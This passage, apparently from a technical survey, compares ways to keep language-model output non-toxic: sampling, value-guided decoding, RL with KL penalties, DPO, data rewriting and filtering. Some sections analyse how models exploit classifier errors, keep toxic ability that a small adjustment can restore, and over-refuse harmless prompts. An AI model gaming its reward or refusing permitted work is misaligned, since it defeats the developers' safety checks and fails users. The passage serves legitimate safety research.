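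Blockwise selection took three times as long as best-of-n with the same number of candidates, although both generate about the same amount of text. The extra time probably comes from stopping every 16 tokens to score 16 prefixes. At these rates, a 500-token answer would take about 16 seconds with blockwise selection instead of 5, but the first words could appear after half a second.

Blockwise selection also took ten times as long as the base model. Compared with drawing candidates one at a time until one passes, it would save time only on prompts where fewer than about one candidate in ten passes.

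### Resampling a population of partial answers

*Sequential Monte Carlo* is a general statistical method that carries many partial answers forward at once:

1. Start N partial answers.
2. Extend each by a token or a block, drawn from the base model.
3. Give each a weight equal to V after the extension divided by V before it.
4. Draw N partial answers from this population, with replacement, in proportion to their weights. Promising ones may appear several times and poor ones drop out.
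5. Repeat until all the answers are complete. In the last round, use the classifier's actual verdict in place of V.
6. Release one of the passing answers at random.

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) applies this to language models. Its "twist" functions are learned estimates that serve as V.

On the email prompt, about 900 of 1,000 partial answers would start with opening A ("Thank you for your message") and 100 with opening B. Resampling them with weights of 0.98/0.922 for A and 0.40/0.922 for B would give about 957 with A and 43 with B. Opening B's share would then be 4.3%, the same as with the filter.

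Later rounds can correct a wrong estimate. Suppose the value model estimates V for B as 0.80 instead of 0.40. B then makes up 8.3% of the population after the first round, about twice the correct share. By the end, 40% of the answers that begin with B pass, compared with 98% of those that begin with A. Each passing answer gets a weight of 1/0.80 if it begins with B and 1/0.98 if it begins with A. These weights bring B back to its correct share of 4.3%.

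Sequential Monte Carlo therefore converges to the exact filtered distribution as the population grows, even when V is wrong, as long as V isn't zero for a prefix that could still pass. Token reweighting, value thresholds and blockwise selection don't correct for errors in V this way. With a small population, the result of sequential Monte Carlo is only approximate. Repeated resampling also tends to leave many copies of the same few openings. If none of the N answers passes, the system still needs a fallback.

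This correction takes a lot of compute because the system generates N tokens for every one it releases. It also can't safely show any text until the end, because a later round may discard it. When most candidates for a prompt pass, rejection sampling gives the exact distribution with much less compute.

The table compares the methods by the number of value estimates per released token, assuming that sequential Monte Carlo resamples after every block of M tokens.

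| Method | Value estimates per token | Delay before text can appear | Exact filtered distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting by exp(λV) | One call for all tokens, or one per token considered | One token | No |
| Value threshold | 1, or up to 40 after a rejection | One token | No |
| Best of K blocks | K/M | One block | No |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | N/M | Whole answer | Only as N grows |
| Rejection sampling | None | Whole answer | Yes |

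### Calculating V with a simpler model

A learned V applies to a single constraint, so a new definition of toxicity requires new labels and new training. Another approach is to train a model that imitates the base model but is simple enough that V can be calculated exactly. Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026) do this with a *hidden Markov model* in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*. A hidden Markov model moves through a sequence of hidden states, each with fixed probabilities for the token it produces and for the state that follows.

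The future depends on the past only through the current state, so the system can calculate V backwards from the end. Suppose a simple toxicity classifier gives each token v a weight w(v) between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights to get the probability that a text is harmless. Let E(z, k) be the average of this product over the next k tokens, starting from state z. Then E(z, 0) is 1, and

E(z, k) = Σ_z′ q(z′ | z) × [Σ_v q(v | z′) × w(v)] × E(z′, k − 1),

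where q(z′ | z) is the probability of moving to state z′ and q(v | z′) is the probability that z′ produces token v. The system calculates these values once, stores them and looks them up during generation. A new constraint of this kind needs new token weights but no retraining of the hidden Markov model.

An earlier method by some of the same researchers, TRACE (2025, unrelated to the guard benchmark of that name), combined a hidden Markov model with this kind of classifier. But a hidden Markov model retains little information about the text so far. When Yidou-Weng and colleagues trained one to imitate GPT-2 Large, it predicted almost the same next words after "they fired the coach after just one" as it did when "employee" replaced "coach". Their new method, Learning to Look Ahead (LTLA), uses the base model's hidden state to estimate which state the hidden Markov model should be in. In the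 "coach" example, LTLA correctly made "season" and "game" more likely.

On RealToxicityPrompts, the highest toxicity score among GPT-2 Large's continuations averaged 0.385. A standard hidden Markov model set up like TRACE lowered this to 0.163, and LTLA lowered it to 0.152. A second measure, which the paper calls average toxicity in one place and maximum toxicity in another, fell from 0.254 to 0.016 with the standard model and 0.015 with LTLA. Most of the improvement therefore came from looking ahead, and much less from LTLA's better memory. The classifier is also a serious limitation because it multiplies one weight per token, so it can't recognise an insult made of harmless words.

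LTLA makes generation 14% slower, which is little for a method that looks ahead at every token. But on the email prompt, rejection sampling generates only 8.5% more text than the base model alone. By this measure, LTLA uses less compute than rejection sampling only when fewer than about 88% of samples are accepted.

### Earlier guided decoders and SASA

Several earlier systems steered generation without estimating V. GeDi trained a language model to write toxic or non-toxic text on request and used it to estimate which tokens fit each kind. DExperts raised the probability of tokens that were likely under a model trained on non-toxic text and lowered the probability of those that were likely under a model trained on toxic text. Reward-Augmented Decoding (RAD) scored the text so far with a separate reward model, which processed text from left to right so that it could reuse earlier computation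 at each token.

Ko, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, replaced the separate model with a straight boundary through the base model's own hidden states. Their method, SASA, works as follows:

1. Run about 2 million labelled online comments through the base model and record the hidden state at the end of each.
2. Calculate the average state for toxic comments, the average for non-toxic comments, and how the states vary around these averages. A formula turns these into the boundary, with no training loop.
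3. During generation, measure how far each likely next token would put the text on the non-toxic side.
4. Convert these distances into shares that add up to one, multiply each token's probability by exp(β × share), rescale and draw.

SASA's last step has the same form as controlled decoding, but the distance it uses isn't a value function because it reflects only the text so far, like a streaming guard's score. In one example, with a prompt that contains "I hate you" and ends with "I wish you", SASA cut the probability of "die" as the next word from 3% to 0.3%.

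Ko and colleagues compared the systems on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with GPT-2 Large as the base model. RAD and SASA are at their strongest settings.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Probability of toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.327 | 19.1% | 6.6 |
| GeDi | 0.242 | 5.5% | 60.0 |
| DExperts | 0.201 | 2.1% | 32.4 |
| RAD | 0.114 | 1.2% | 10.1 |
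| SASA | 0.083 | 0.8% | 12.1 |

The figures for GeDi and DExperts come from the RAD paper, and an older version of Perspective may have produced them. Yidou-Weng and colleagues list the same perplexity for GeDi, 60.03, but a maximum toxicity of 0.363 instead of 0.242, so scores from different papers can't be compared directly.

SASA also ran faster than RAD. On GPT-2 Large, the test took 2.1 hours without steering, 2.9 with SASA and 5.5 with RAD, though Ko and colleagues hadn't optimised any of the code. On prompts chosen because they reliably provoke toxic text, SASA lowered the probability of toxicity from 97.4% to 44.7% for Llama 2 7B and from 89.2% to 17.1% for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction tuning may make toxicity easier to read from the hidden states.

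These results depend heavily on temperature. Saglam and Kalogerias reran several of the methods on the same difficult prompts with GPT-2 Large at a temperature of 0.1. SASA barely reduced expected maximum toxicity, from 0.59 for the base model to 0.58. RAD reduced it to 0.13 but raised perplexity from 4.1 to 7.2. They explain that at such a low temperature, one token often has nearly all the probability, and SASA's adjustment is too small to change that. They were testing a competing method and used weaker SASA settings than the strongest in the original paper, but their explanation is plausible. Builders should test steering at the temperature their product will use.

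### How errors in V affect the answer

An exponential can turn a small error in V into a large error in a token's probability. Einbinder and colleagues calculate the worst case for a single token. If every estimate of V is within η of the truth, the share of probability that ends up on the wrong tokens is at most

tanh(λη/2).

When η is 0.1, this is 1% for a λ of 0.2, 10% for a λ of 2, and 46% for a λ of 10. A λ large enough to eliminate toxic endings therefore also lets errors in V decide many of the draws, and this risk recurs at every token.

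Errors in V affect value filtering only when they move a token across the threshold. V usually changes little from one token to the next, so once a prefix is close to the threshold, most possible next tokens are too, and small errors determine which ones pass. When Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to V, the harmlessness of filtered answers on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 0.935 to as low as 0.85. Even so, value filtering did better than controlled decoding in 14 of the 15 comparisons they made with and without noise.

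Even without added noise, the value function's predicted rates of safe answers differed from the actual rates by an average of 13 to 20 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the part of the answer. Some gap is expected because training gave unsafe answers extra weight. Calibrating the threshold compensates for a consistent error of this kind, but multiplying token probabilities by V or exp(λV) doesn't.

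Blockwise selection shares best-of-n's tendency to pick overrated candidates, and repeats it at every block.

### Faults that appear only at the end

Steering also fails when nothing earlier in the text shows how it will end. For example, the last line of a warm tribute to a colleague might turn it into mockery. If sincere and mocking tributes begin alike, V is the same for both until the last line, so it can't guide the choice of opening. At the last line, steering can only force a different ending, which may not fit the rest. Rejection sampling would discard the whole tribute and start again.

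Published tests provide little evidence about such cases. On HH-RLHF, Einbinder and colleagues' value head scored 0.95 at separating safe from unsafe answers in the first quarter of the text and 0.96 in the last, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The prompt and the first sentences evidently determined most outcomes. If the prompt alone had determined them, V would be nearly the same for every possible next token, and steering would have little effect however accurate the estimates were. Anyone planning such a system should first check that V differs between continuations of the same prefix, just as a classifier has to distinguish between answers to the same prompt.

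### Loss of fluency

Steering makes the model use words it would otherwise rarely produce. In Ko and colleagues' comparison, perplexity nearly doubled with SASA and rose by about half with RAD. In the LTLA paper's own test, LTLA raised perplexity by only 17%, from 25.6 to 29.8.

Lower perplexity doesn't always mean better text. In tests by Yidou-Weng and colleagues, FUDGE lowered perplexity to 13.0, about half the base model's. But the share of distinct word pairs in its output, a rough measure of variety, also fell, from 0.87 to 0.78. They attribute such results to a model producing a narrow range of safe, repetitive continuations. A builder who checked only toxicity and perplexity would count this as a success on both, so people need to read the steered answers as well.

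## Building the constraint into the training objective

Steering adds computation at every token and often makes the text less natural. A developer can instead train the model until its ordinary output follows the filter's distribution, so that each query takes one draft and no value estimates. Reinforcement learning, a standard way of training chat models, can target exactly this distribution with the right reward.

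### From a reward to a filter

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Developers usually also penalise the model for moving away from the base model. For a given prompt, let p(y) be the base model's probability for an answer y, π(y) the probability under the model in training, r(y) the reward and β the weight of the penalty. Training tries to maximise

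J = average of r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ p),

where KL(π ‖ p) is the average of ln(π(y)/p(y)), and both averages run over answers drawn from π. Three lines of algebra give the ideal solution:

J = average of [r(y) − β × ln(π(y)/p(y))]

= −β × average of ln[π(y) / (p(y) × exp(r(y)/β))]

= β × ln(Z) − β × KL(π ‖ p\*), with p\*(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Z is the constant that makes p\* sum to one, and it doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so J is highest when π equals p\*. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

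If the reward is 0 for an answer that passes the toxicity classifier and −L for one that fails, passing answers keep their relative probabilities in p\*, and each failing answer's weight is multiplied by exp(−L/β). As L/β grows without limit, the probability of a failing answer goes to zero and Z approaches the acceptance rate a. In the limit, each passing answer has probability p(y)/a, the same as under rejection sampling. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) proves the same limit for a fixed reward and a β that shrinks to zero.

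Korbak, Perez and Buckley point out that this view separates two kinds of failure. The target can be wrong, for example because the classifier makes mistakes, or the training can fail to reach it.

### Why training misses the target

Penalties used in practice are finite, so even a perfectly trained model produces some failing answers. The table shows the share of failing answers for the toe prompt and for a prompt where one candidate in a hundred passes.

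| Penalty L, in multiples of β | Failing answers, acceptance rate 0.78 | Failing answers, acceptance rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 99% |
| 1 | 9.4% | 97% |
| 5 | 0.19% | 40% |
| 10 | 0.0013% | 0.45% |

A penalty that nearly eliminates failures on the toe prompt can leave many on the harder one. The developer could raise L or lower β, but if β is exactly zero, nothing in the objective keeps the model close to the base model. Every model that writes only passing answers then gets the highest possible reward, including one that replies to everything with the same polite sentence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this distribution collapse and cite cases from translation, summarisation and dialogue in which models trained for reward alone became less fluent and less varied. Kruszewski and colleagues add that the reward dominates each update when β is very small, so the model can lose variety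 during training even though the target still has it.

The model also learns only from the answers it samples. If one answer in 10,000 is toxic, a training run that samples 10,000 answers has a 37% chance of including no toxic ones. On a prompt where almost no answers pass, the run may not include a good answer either.

Finally, a model that can't match the target exactly has to miss it in some way, and the direction of the KL divergence determines which way. Suppose that three quarters of the passing answers to the toe prompt are jokes about furniture and one quarter are jokes about the dark. One trained model writes only furniture jokes. Another keeps both kinds in the right ratio but writes a toxic answer 1% of the time. If q is the exact filtered distribution, their divergences in nats are:

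| Trained model | Reverse KL, KL(π ‖ q) | Forward KL, KL(q ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|
| Only furniture jokes | 0.29 | Infinite |
| Both kinds, 1% toxic | Infinite | 0.01 |

Reverse KL penalizes a model for writing anything the filter would reject, while forward KL penalizes it for dropping anything the filter would pass. The derivation above ends in a reverse KL, so ordinary reinforcement learning risks losing rare but acceptable answers. The risk is smaller with a finite penalty. The furniture-only model scores better under reverse KL here only if L is more than about 33 times β.

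*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning uses reverse KL anyway because reverse KL needs samples only from the model in training, whereas forward KL needs samples from the target. *Distributional policy gradients* avoid the need for target samples by weighting answers drawn from the current model π. An answer y gets the weight p(y)/π(y) if it passes the filter and 0 if it fails. An acceptable answer that the model has become much less likely to produce therefore gets a large weight, but large weights also make training noisy. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, reduce the noise by subtracting Z from every weight. For a pass/fail filter, Z is the acceptance rate.

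Kruszewski and colleagues built a family of objectives that runs from forward to reverse KL and tested it on computer-checked mathematical proofs. Objectives near the reverse end gave the highest share of correct proofs on a single attempt. Objectives near the forward end solved the most problems when the model had 256 attempts. In toxicity filtering, the rare acceptable answers at risk could include those in a minority dialect, so the choice between forward and reverse KL may affect which dialects and topics the model covers.

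### Fine-tuning on accepted candidates

The simplest way to train towards the filter's distribution is to save the outputs that pass the filter and fine-tune the model on them. This minimises the average of −ln π(y) over accepted candidates, which is the same as minimising the forward KL. Each training text takes 1/a draws on average, and the training itself is an ordinary fine-tuning run.

*Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, by Wang, Ping and colleagues, applies a version of this to models with up to 530 billion parameters. Its method, SGEAT, has the model generate 100,000 documents, scores them with Perspective, keeps the less toxic half and fine-tunes the model on it. The paper compares SGEAT with DAPT, which fine-tunes on the least toxic 2% of 7.5 million web documents, and with a filter that took four times as long as ordinary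 generation. The table gives results for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The toxicity columns show the probability of toxicity, and accuracy is averaged over nine language tasks.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 90% | 51% | 10.18 | 54.3% |
| DAPT | 79% | 33% | 10.40 | 54.7% |
| SGEAT | 75% | 28% | 11.22 | 54.6% |
| Filter | 78% | 28% | 10.18 | 54.3% |

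Training the model on its own output made it about as non-toxic as filtering did, without the fourfold slowdown. But this filter was much weaker than the one Welbl and colleagues ran on a model of similar size, which brought the figure for toxic prompts down to 31%. Wang and colleagues also used Perspective both to choose SGEAT's training text and to grade the results, though they found that its scores correlated strongly with human ratings.

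Larger models were no more toxic than small ones trained on the same text, but they were harder to detoxify. SGEAT cut toxic output by 37% in a model with 8 billion parameters and by 27% in the largest model. For large models, training only small added layers gave a better trade-off between toxicity and perplexity than retraining the original weights.

Fine-tuning on accepted candidates works poorly when few pass. In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma 2B to write 30-token texts containing the word "amazing". Before training, about one in 435 of its texts contained the word. Fine-tuning on the accepted texts soon stopped improving the model. Distributional policy gradients kept improving it, because it produced more acceptable texts as it learned. When training started from a version prompted to use the word, the acceptance rate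 reached 0.416 after 800,000 samples, up from 0.0023 for the original model. Prompting alone also raised the acceptance rate, but it made the texts more alike and put the word near the start. Prompting a model to be polite could distort its answers in a similar way.

### Distilling best-of-n

Developers can also train a model to imitate best-of-n, so that one draw is as good as the best of many. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, show that the best-of-n distribution is itself the ideal solution of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The penalty's weight β is 1/(n − 1), and the reward for an answer, apart from a small correction for ties, is

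ln(share of the base model's candidates that score no better).

For a toxicity filter, "better" means less toxic. The best answer gets a reward of 0, the median answer gets ln(0.5), or −0.69, and one at the edge of the worst 1% gets −4.6. This reward therefore discourages bad answers more than it encourages excellent ones. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) reaches a similar equivalence and proves that best-of-n gives the highest possible win rate for a given KL divergence.

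Their distillation methods differ mainly in the divergence they minimise and the samples they need:

- BOND minimises a weighted average of forward and reverse KL. It estimates an answer's rank by comparing it with a few other candidates for the same prompt, 16 in one experiment. To avoid drawing large sets, it can repeatedly distil best-of-2, each time starting from the improved model. Four perfect rounds would equal best-of-16.
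- BoNBoN draws n candidates per prompt, trains the model to write the best one, and adds a second term that contrasts the best with the worst.
- Variational best-of-n, from Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, minimises reverse KL. It estimates the score distribution for each prompt once, before training, so a larger n needs no further samples.

The last method takes little computation to prepare. For each of 5,000 prompts, a statistical test could not distinguish the score distribution estimated from 250 samples from one estimated from 600. Even 32 samples per prompt, which took ten minutes on one A100, gave competitive results.

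Amini and colleagues trained a small model to write positive film reviews, using each method at several strengths. They then selected the trained models that no other beat on both reward and KL divergence. Variational best-of-n produced 50% of these, ordinary reinforcement learning 33%, direct preference optimisation 10% and BoNBoN 7%. Running best-of-n itself still did better than any of them. In BOND's summarisation experiment, using both directions of KL brought the model closer to the best-of-n distribution than using either alone.

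Neither experiment was about toxicity. If the classifier measured toxicity, a distilled model would share best-of-n's tendency to avoid subjects that the classifier scores as slightly more toxic, even when every candidate is harmless. A pass/fail reward stops pushing the model once all its outputs pass.

### Rewards, penalties and constraints

Reinforcement learning can also use the toxicity score directly. *Quark* (2022) trained GPT-2 using scores from a commercial toxicity service as the reward. The method samples answers, sorts them into bands by reward and labels each with a token for its band. It then trains the model to write each answer given its label, with a KL penalty. When the model is in use, the system supplies the label for the best band. This reduced toxicity according to both Perspective and human judges, while fluency and variety stayed similar to the original model's. Quark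 did better than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with fewer parameters and less training time.

A single reward forces the developer to decide in advance how much helpfulness a given reduction in toxicity is worth. *Safe RLHF* (2023) separates the two by training a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes it out, the aim is to

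maximise the average reward, subject to average cost ≤ d,

where d is the limit the developer chooses. Training turns the constraint into a penalty and maximises the average of

reward − λ × (cost − d).

Training raises λ, the weight on harm, when the average harm score is above the limit d and lowers it when the score is below. The developer therefore chooses d instead of a fixed weight. A KL penalty also keeps the model close to its starting point.

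This takes more labelling than an ordinary toxicity classifier. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that the cost model learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked which answer is safer and whether each one is safe. Training also takes a lot of computation because the system has to keep generating and scoring new answers.

The constraint limits only the average cost. Suppose d is 0, 99 answers have a cost of −0.1 each, and one abusive answer has a cost of 9.9. The average is 0, so the model meets the constraint. *Safe RLHF* uses the average because guaranteeing safety for every answer is too hard. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that the method does not formally guarantee that the model meets even this constraint, and proposes a framework that bounds the probability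 of violating it. Developers who want to avoid retraining can use a similar penalty to choose among best-of-n candidates, as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) does with two 3-billion-parameter models.

### Learning from pairs and from bad examples

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) needs neither a reward model nor new samples during training. It rearranges the ideal solution p\* to express the reward through the model itself: r(y) equals β × ln(π(y)/p(y)) plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, the loss is

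−ln σ( β × ln[π(y⁺)/p(y⁺)] − β × ln[π(y⁻)/p(y⁻)] ),

where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A running toxicity filter produces suitable pairs for free whenever it rejects one candidate and accepts another for the same prompt.

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. If training makes the preferred answer half as likely and the rejected one a hundredth as likely, the loss falls, even though the model writes the preferred answer less often. The lost probability goes to answers that aren't in the preference data. In the summarisation test by Amini and colleagues, DPO was competitive at low temperatures but much worse at 0.75 and 1, where the model writes unlikely answers more often.

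*Unlikelihood training*, which Sean Welleck and colleagues proposed in 2019, directly lowers the probability of bad text. Ordinary training minimises −ln π(token) for each token of a good text. Unlikelihood training adds −ln(1 − π(token)) for each token to avoid, and this term grows as the model assigns that token a higher probability. It needs only labelled examples and takes about as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning. But most words in an insult are harmless, and penalising every token of "you are a" followed by a slur also makes "you are a" less likely in a compliment. Labelling individual words avoids this but takes more work.

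DIRECTOR, a method from 2022, gives the model a second output that classifies each possible next token as desirable or undesirable. During generation, the system multiplies each token's usual probability by the classifier's probability that the token is desirable. The two outputs share nearly all their computation, so this takes little more time than ordinary generation. DIRECTOR combines training with steering, and like FUDGE it can learn from labels on whole texts.

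### Changing the training text

All the methods so far start from a model that has already learned to produce abuse. A developer can instead change the text used in the first stage of training. The crudest way is to delete toxic documents, which damaged coverage of some groups and dialects in experiments by Welbl and colleagues. Alternatively, the developer can keep all the text, mark each passage as toxic or non-toxic before training, and supply the non-toxic marker when the model is in use. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of this kind with GPT-2.

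Rewriting removes the abuse and tries to keep the content. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, use these steps:

1. Train a small model on toxic text, so that it favours toxic words.
2. Ask a larger model to rewrite each toxic passage without changing its meaning.
3. While it writes, compare the two models' next-token probabilities and suppress the tokens that the toxic model favours most strongly by comparison.
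4. Produce several rewrites at different temperatures and keep the one with the best weighted average of non-toxicity and similarity to the original.

Researchers rewrote a collection of hate speech and fine-tuned four existing models on the rewritten text. For GPT-2 XL, the probability of toxicity fell from 42% to 18%, and expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.43 to 0.20. The test prompts came from ToxiGen and included statements about disability, a category the researchers had left out of the rewritten text to test whether the effect would generalise.

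Shao and colleagues argue that cleaning the data stops a model from learning toxicity in the first place. Their experiment doesn't test this, because all four models had been trained on ordinary web text before the fine-tuning. They also used the Detoxify classifier both to help choose the rewrites and to score the trained models, so part of the improvement may reflect the classifier's errors.

In 2025 Pratyush Maini and colleagues trained models from the start on text prepared for safety. They filtered and rewrote text, added examples of refusals and explanations of why some content is harmful, and tagged harmful passages so that the model could later be steered away from such content. This approach is practical only for those who train models from scratch, and it fixes the definition of harm very early.

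### When the model learns what the classifier misses

A model trained on a classifier's labels also learns the classifier's errors. On the toe prompt, a model trained perfectly on those labels would still write toxic answers 2.6% of the time, the same rate that remains after filtering. The classifier caught 90% of the base model's toxic answers, but it would catch none of the trained model's, because the only toxic answers left would be those it labels as non-toxic.

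With the pass/fail reward, the ideal solution makes no answer more than 1/a times as likely as before, which at least limits the damage. A graded reward has no such limit. Suppose the politely contemptuous 0.1% of candidates from the best-of-n example get a perfect reward of 1, while the others are harmless and get 0.95. With β at 0.01, the ideal solution multiplies the weight of the contemptuous answers by e⁵, or about 148, relative to the others, so they make up 13% of the output. If every passing answer got the same reward, they would stay at 0.1%.

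A KL penalty doesn't necessarily prevent this. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites evidence that, at the same divergence from the base model, training with an explicit penalty yields more of the reward being optimised than training without one, but no more true quality. Stopping training early may therefore work just as well.

Sessa and colleagues conjecture that a reward based on ranks may be harder to exploit than one based on raw scores. As with a filter, the surest remedy is independent grading, which the developer can also use to decide when to stop training. If people find toxic answers that the classifier missed, the developer can add them to the classifier's training data. But a second classifier used for grading is no longer independent once the developer uses its scores to choose between models.

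### Toxic ability can remain inside the model

A model that rarely produces toxic text may still be able to produce it. In 2024 Andrew Lee and colleagues examined GPT-2 after using DPO to make it less toxic. The weights that promoted toxic words had hardly changed. Training had shifted the model's internal activations so that its usual prompts no longer triggered those weights, and a small adjustment could undo the effect.

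This result is unsurprising because the objective's reward depends only on what the model writes, and its KL penalty discourages any further change to the output. Neither term trains the model to lose an ability it no longer uses. This matters most if other people can fine-tune the model or if users try hard to provoke it.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *CausalDetox* that DPO changes many parameters and may damage unrelated abilities. They try to find the attention heads (the parts of the network that move information between tokens) that cause toxic output. One version of their method then fine-tunes only those heads, aiming to concentrate toxicity there and unlearn it. They report up to 5.34% more toxicity reduction than competing methods, with fluency preserved. The gain is modest, and a drop in measured toxicity doesn't establish that the model has lost the ability to produce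 toxic text. Removing toxic text from the training data is more direct, but a model that has never read abuse may be worse at recognising it, for instance when a user asks whether a message is insulting.

### Refusals spread to harmless prompts

Refusals easily pass a toxicity classifier. Suppose 10% of candidates for an abusive prompt pass, and half of those are refusals. An exact filter will then refuse half the time on that prompt, although the base model refused only 5% of the time. The filter has no effect on other prompts, but training changes weights that the model uses for every prompt. If the model learns to refuse whenever a prompt contains a slur, it may also refuse to explain what the slur means.

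*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares a model's token probabilities with those of a copy that has extra safety instructions in its prompt. The differences are concentrated in a few positions and tokens, especially the words that open a compliant answer, which suggests that much of the change needed for safety is narrow. The method therefore trains the model on its own answers to match the instructed copy's probabilities at each token, so the probabilities hardly change where the two already agree.

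*EOPSA* (2026) addresses refusals by giving the instructed copy different hints for different prompts. The hints are to refuse harmful requests and to answer harmless ones fully, without safety disclaimers. The model being trained is not shown the hints. This works only if the training prompts are labelled correctly, because a harmless question about a minority group that was mislabelled as harmful would teach the model to refuse it.

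OpenAI introduced safe-completions training with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier refusal training taught models to comply or refuse based on the prompt, whereas safe-completions training bases the reward on the answer. It penalises answers that break the safety policy, with larger penalties for more severe violations, and rewards safe answers according to how helpful they are. A flat refusal is safe but not very helpful, so the model has a reason to offer what help it safely can. For example, if asked for a cruel wedding speech, it could write a teasing one. The method still depends on other models to score safety and helpfulness, and their errors become part of the reward.

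### No single answer is ruled out

Fine-tuning can't reduce the probability of a toxic answer to zero because, as Kim and colleagues point out, a language model gives every token some probability at every step. Masking tokens would make some answers impossible, but it distorts the model's output distribution.

They also prove that training can't reach the filter's distribution in general, assuming that P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems are much harder to solve than to check. For example, a base model might write a puzzle and then a proposed solution, with a filter that passes only correct solutions. The filter only has to check the solution, but a model that reproduced the filtered distribution in one pass would have to determine whether a puzzle had a solution while still writing it. Toxicity is rarely this hard to predict, so the theorem doesn't show how close training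 can get in practice. Kim and colleagues' remedy is to train the model as close to the filter's distribution as possible and keep the filter.

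## Combining training with a filter, and choosing between them

Training a model before filtering its outputs makes failing answers rarer, so fewer draws are needed to get one that passes. The filter then rejects the failing answers that the model still produces. Whether the added training is worthwhile depends mostly on traffic.

### When training pays for itself

Take the earlier mix of prompts, in which 99% have an acceptance rate of 0.95 and 1% have a rate of 0.005. Filtering alone takes 3.04 draws per query on average. Suppose training lifts the rate for the hard prompts to 0.5 and leaves the easy ones unchanged. The average becomes

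0.99 / 0.95 + 0.01 / 0.5 = 1.06 draws.

Training then saves 1.98 generations per query. If training takes as much compute as 10 million generations, the savings equal that compute after about 5 million queries.

A builder can express the compute used in training as a number of generated answers by counting passes through the network. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) estimates that a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, which only processes the text. Training once on a finished answer therefore takes about as much compute as three forward passes. Generating an answer takes about as much arithmetic as one forward pass, if the software stores its earlier computation. Sampling an answer, scoring it with the base model for the KL penalty and training on it together take about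 as much arithmetic as generating five answers, so the compute for 10 million generations would cover training on 2 million answers. Sampling takes a larger share of the running time than of the arithmetic, because the model writes tokens one at a time.

The figure of 5 million queries also applies only if the system keeps sampling until an output passes the filter. Most systems stop sooner, which leaves less compute to save.

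| Sampling budget | Draws per query, before training | After training | Queries to break even | Fallbacks before | Fallbacks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 3.04 | 1.06 | 5 million | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 1.83 | 1.06 | 13 million | 0.61% | Under 0.01% |
| 20 | 1.23 | 1.06 | 59 million | 0.90% | Under 0.01% |
| 4 | 1.08 | 1.06 | 480 million | 0.98% | 0.06% |

With a cap of four draws, the main reason to train is to reduce fallbacks from one query in 100 to one in 1,600, rather than to save compute. This helps users only if the trained model gives useful answers to the hard prompts. If it reaches an acceptance rate of 0.5 by refusing half the time, the system could have returned those refusals without training.

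With an unlimited budget, a service that handles a million queries a day breaks even in five days, but one that handles a thousand a day needs about 14 years. If the developer replaces the base model every three months and repeats the training, the service needs about 56,000 queries a day to break even before each replacement. Training also has to be repeated for each constraint. Ten customers with ten definitions of toxicity need ten training runs, and each run has to break even on one customer's traffic.

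With a filter, training can also stop early. Raising the hard prompts' acceptance rate from 0.5 to 0.99 would save only another 0.01 draws per query. In the ideal solution for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, it would also increase the model's divergence from the base model on those prompts from 2.0 to 5.2 nats. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, the extra change could make its outputs worse on other prompts.

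### GUARD: train first, then redraw

Kim and colleagues call their combination of training and rejection sampling GUARD. Let q be the base model's distribution conditioned on passing, π the trained model, a_π the trained model's acceptance rate, and q_π the distribution of its answers after filtering. Their theorem is

KL(q ‖ π) = KL(q ‖ q_π) + ln(1/a_π).

Filtering divides the probability of each passing answer by the acceptance rate, so q_π(y) = π(y)/a_π. Therefore ln(q/π) = ln(q/q_π) + ln(1/a_π) for every passing answer, and averaging this equation over answers drawn from q proves the theorem.

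The first term on the right measures how far the released answers are from the ideal ones, and the second measures how many draws they take. Neither term can be negative, so training that lowers the forward KL on the left also lowers the upper limit on both.

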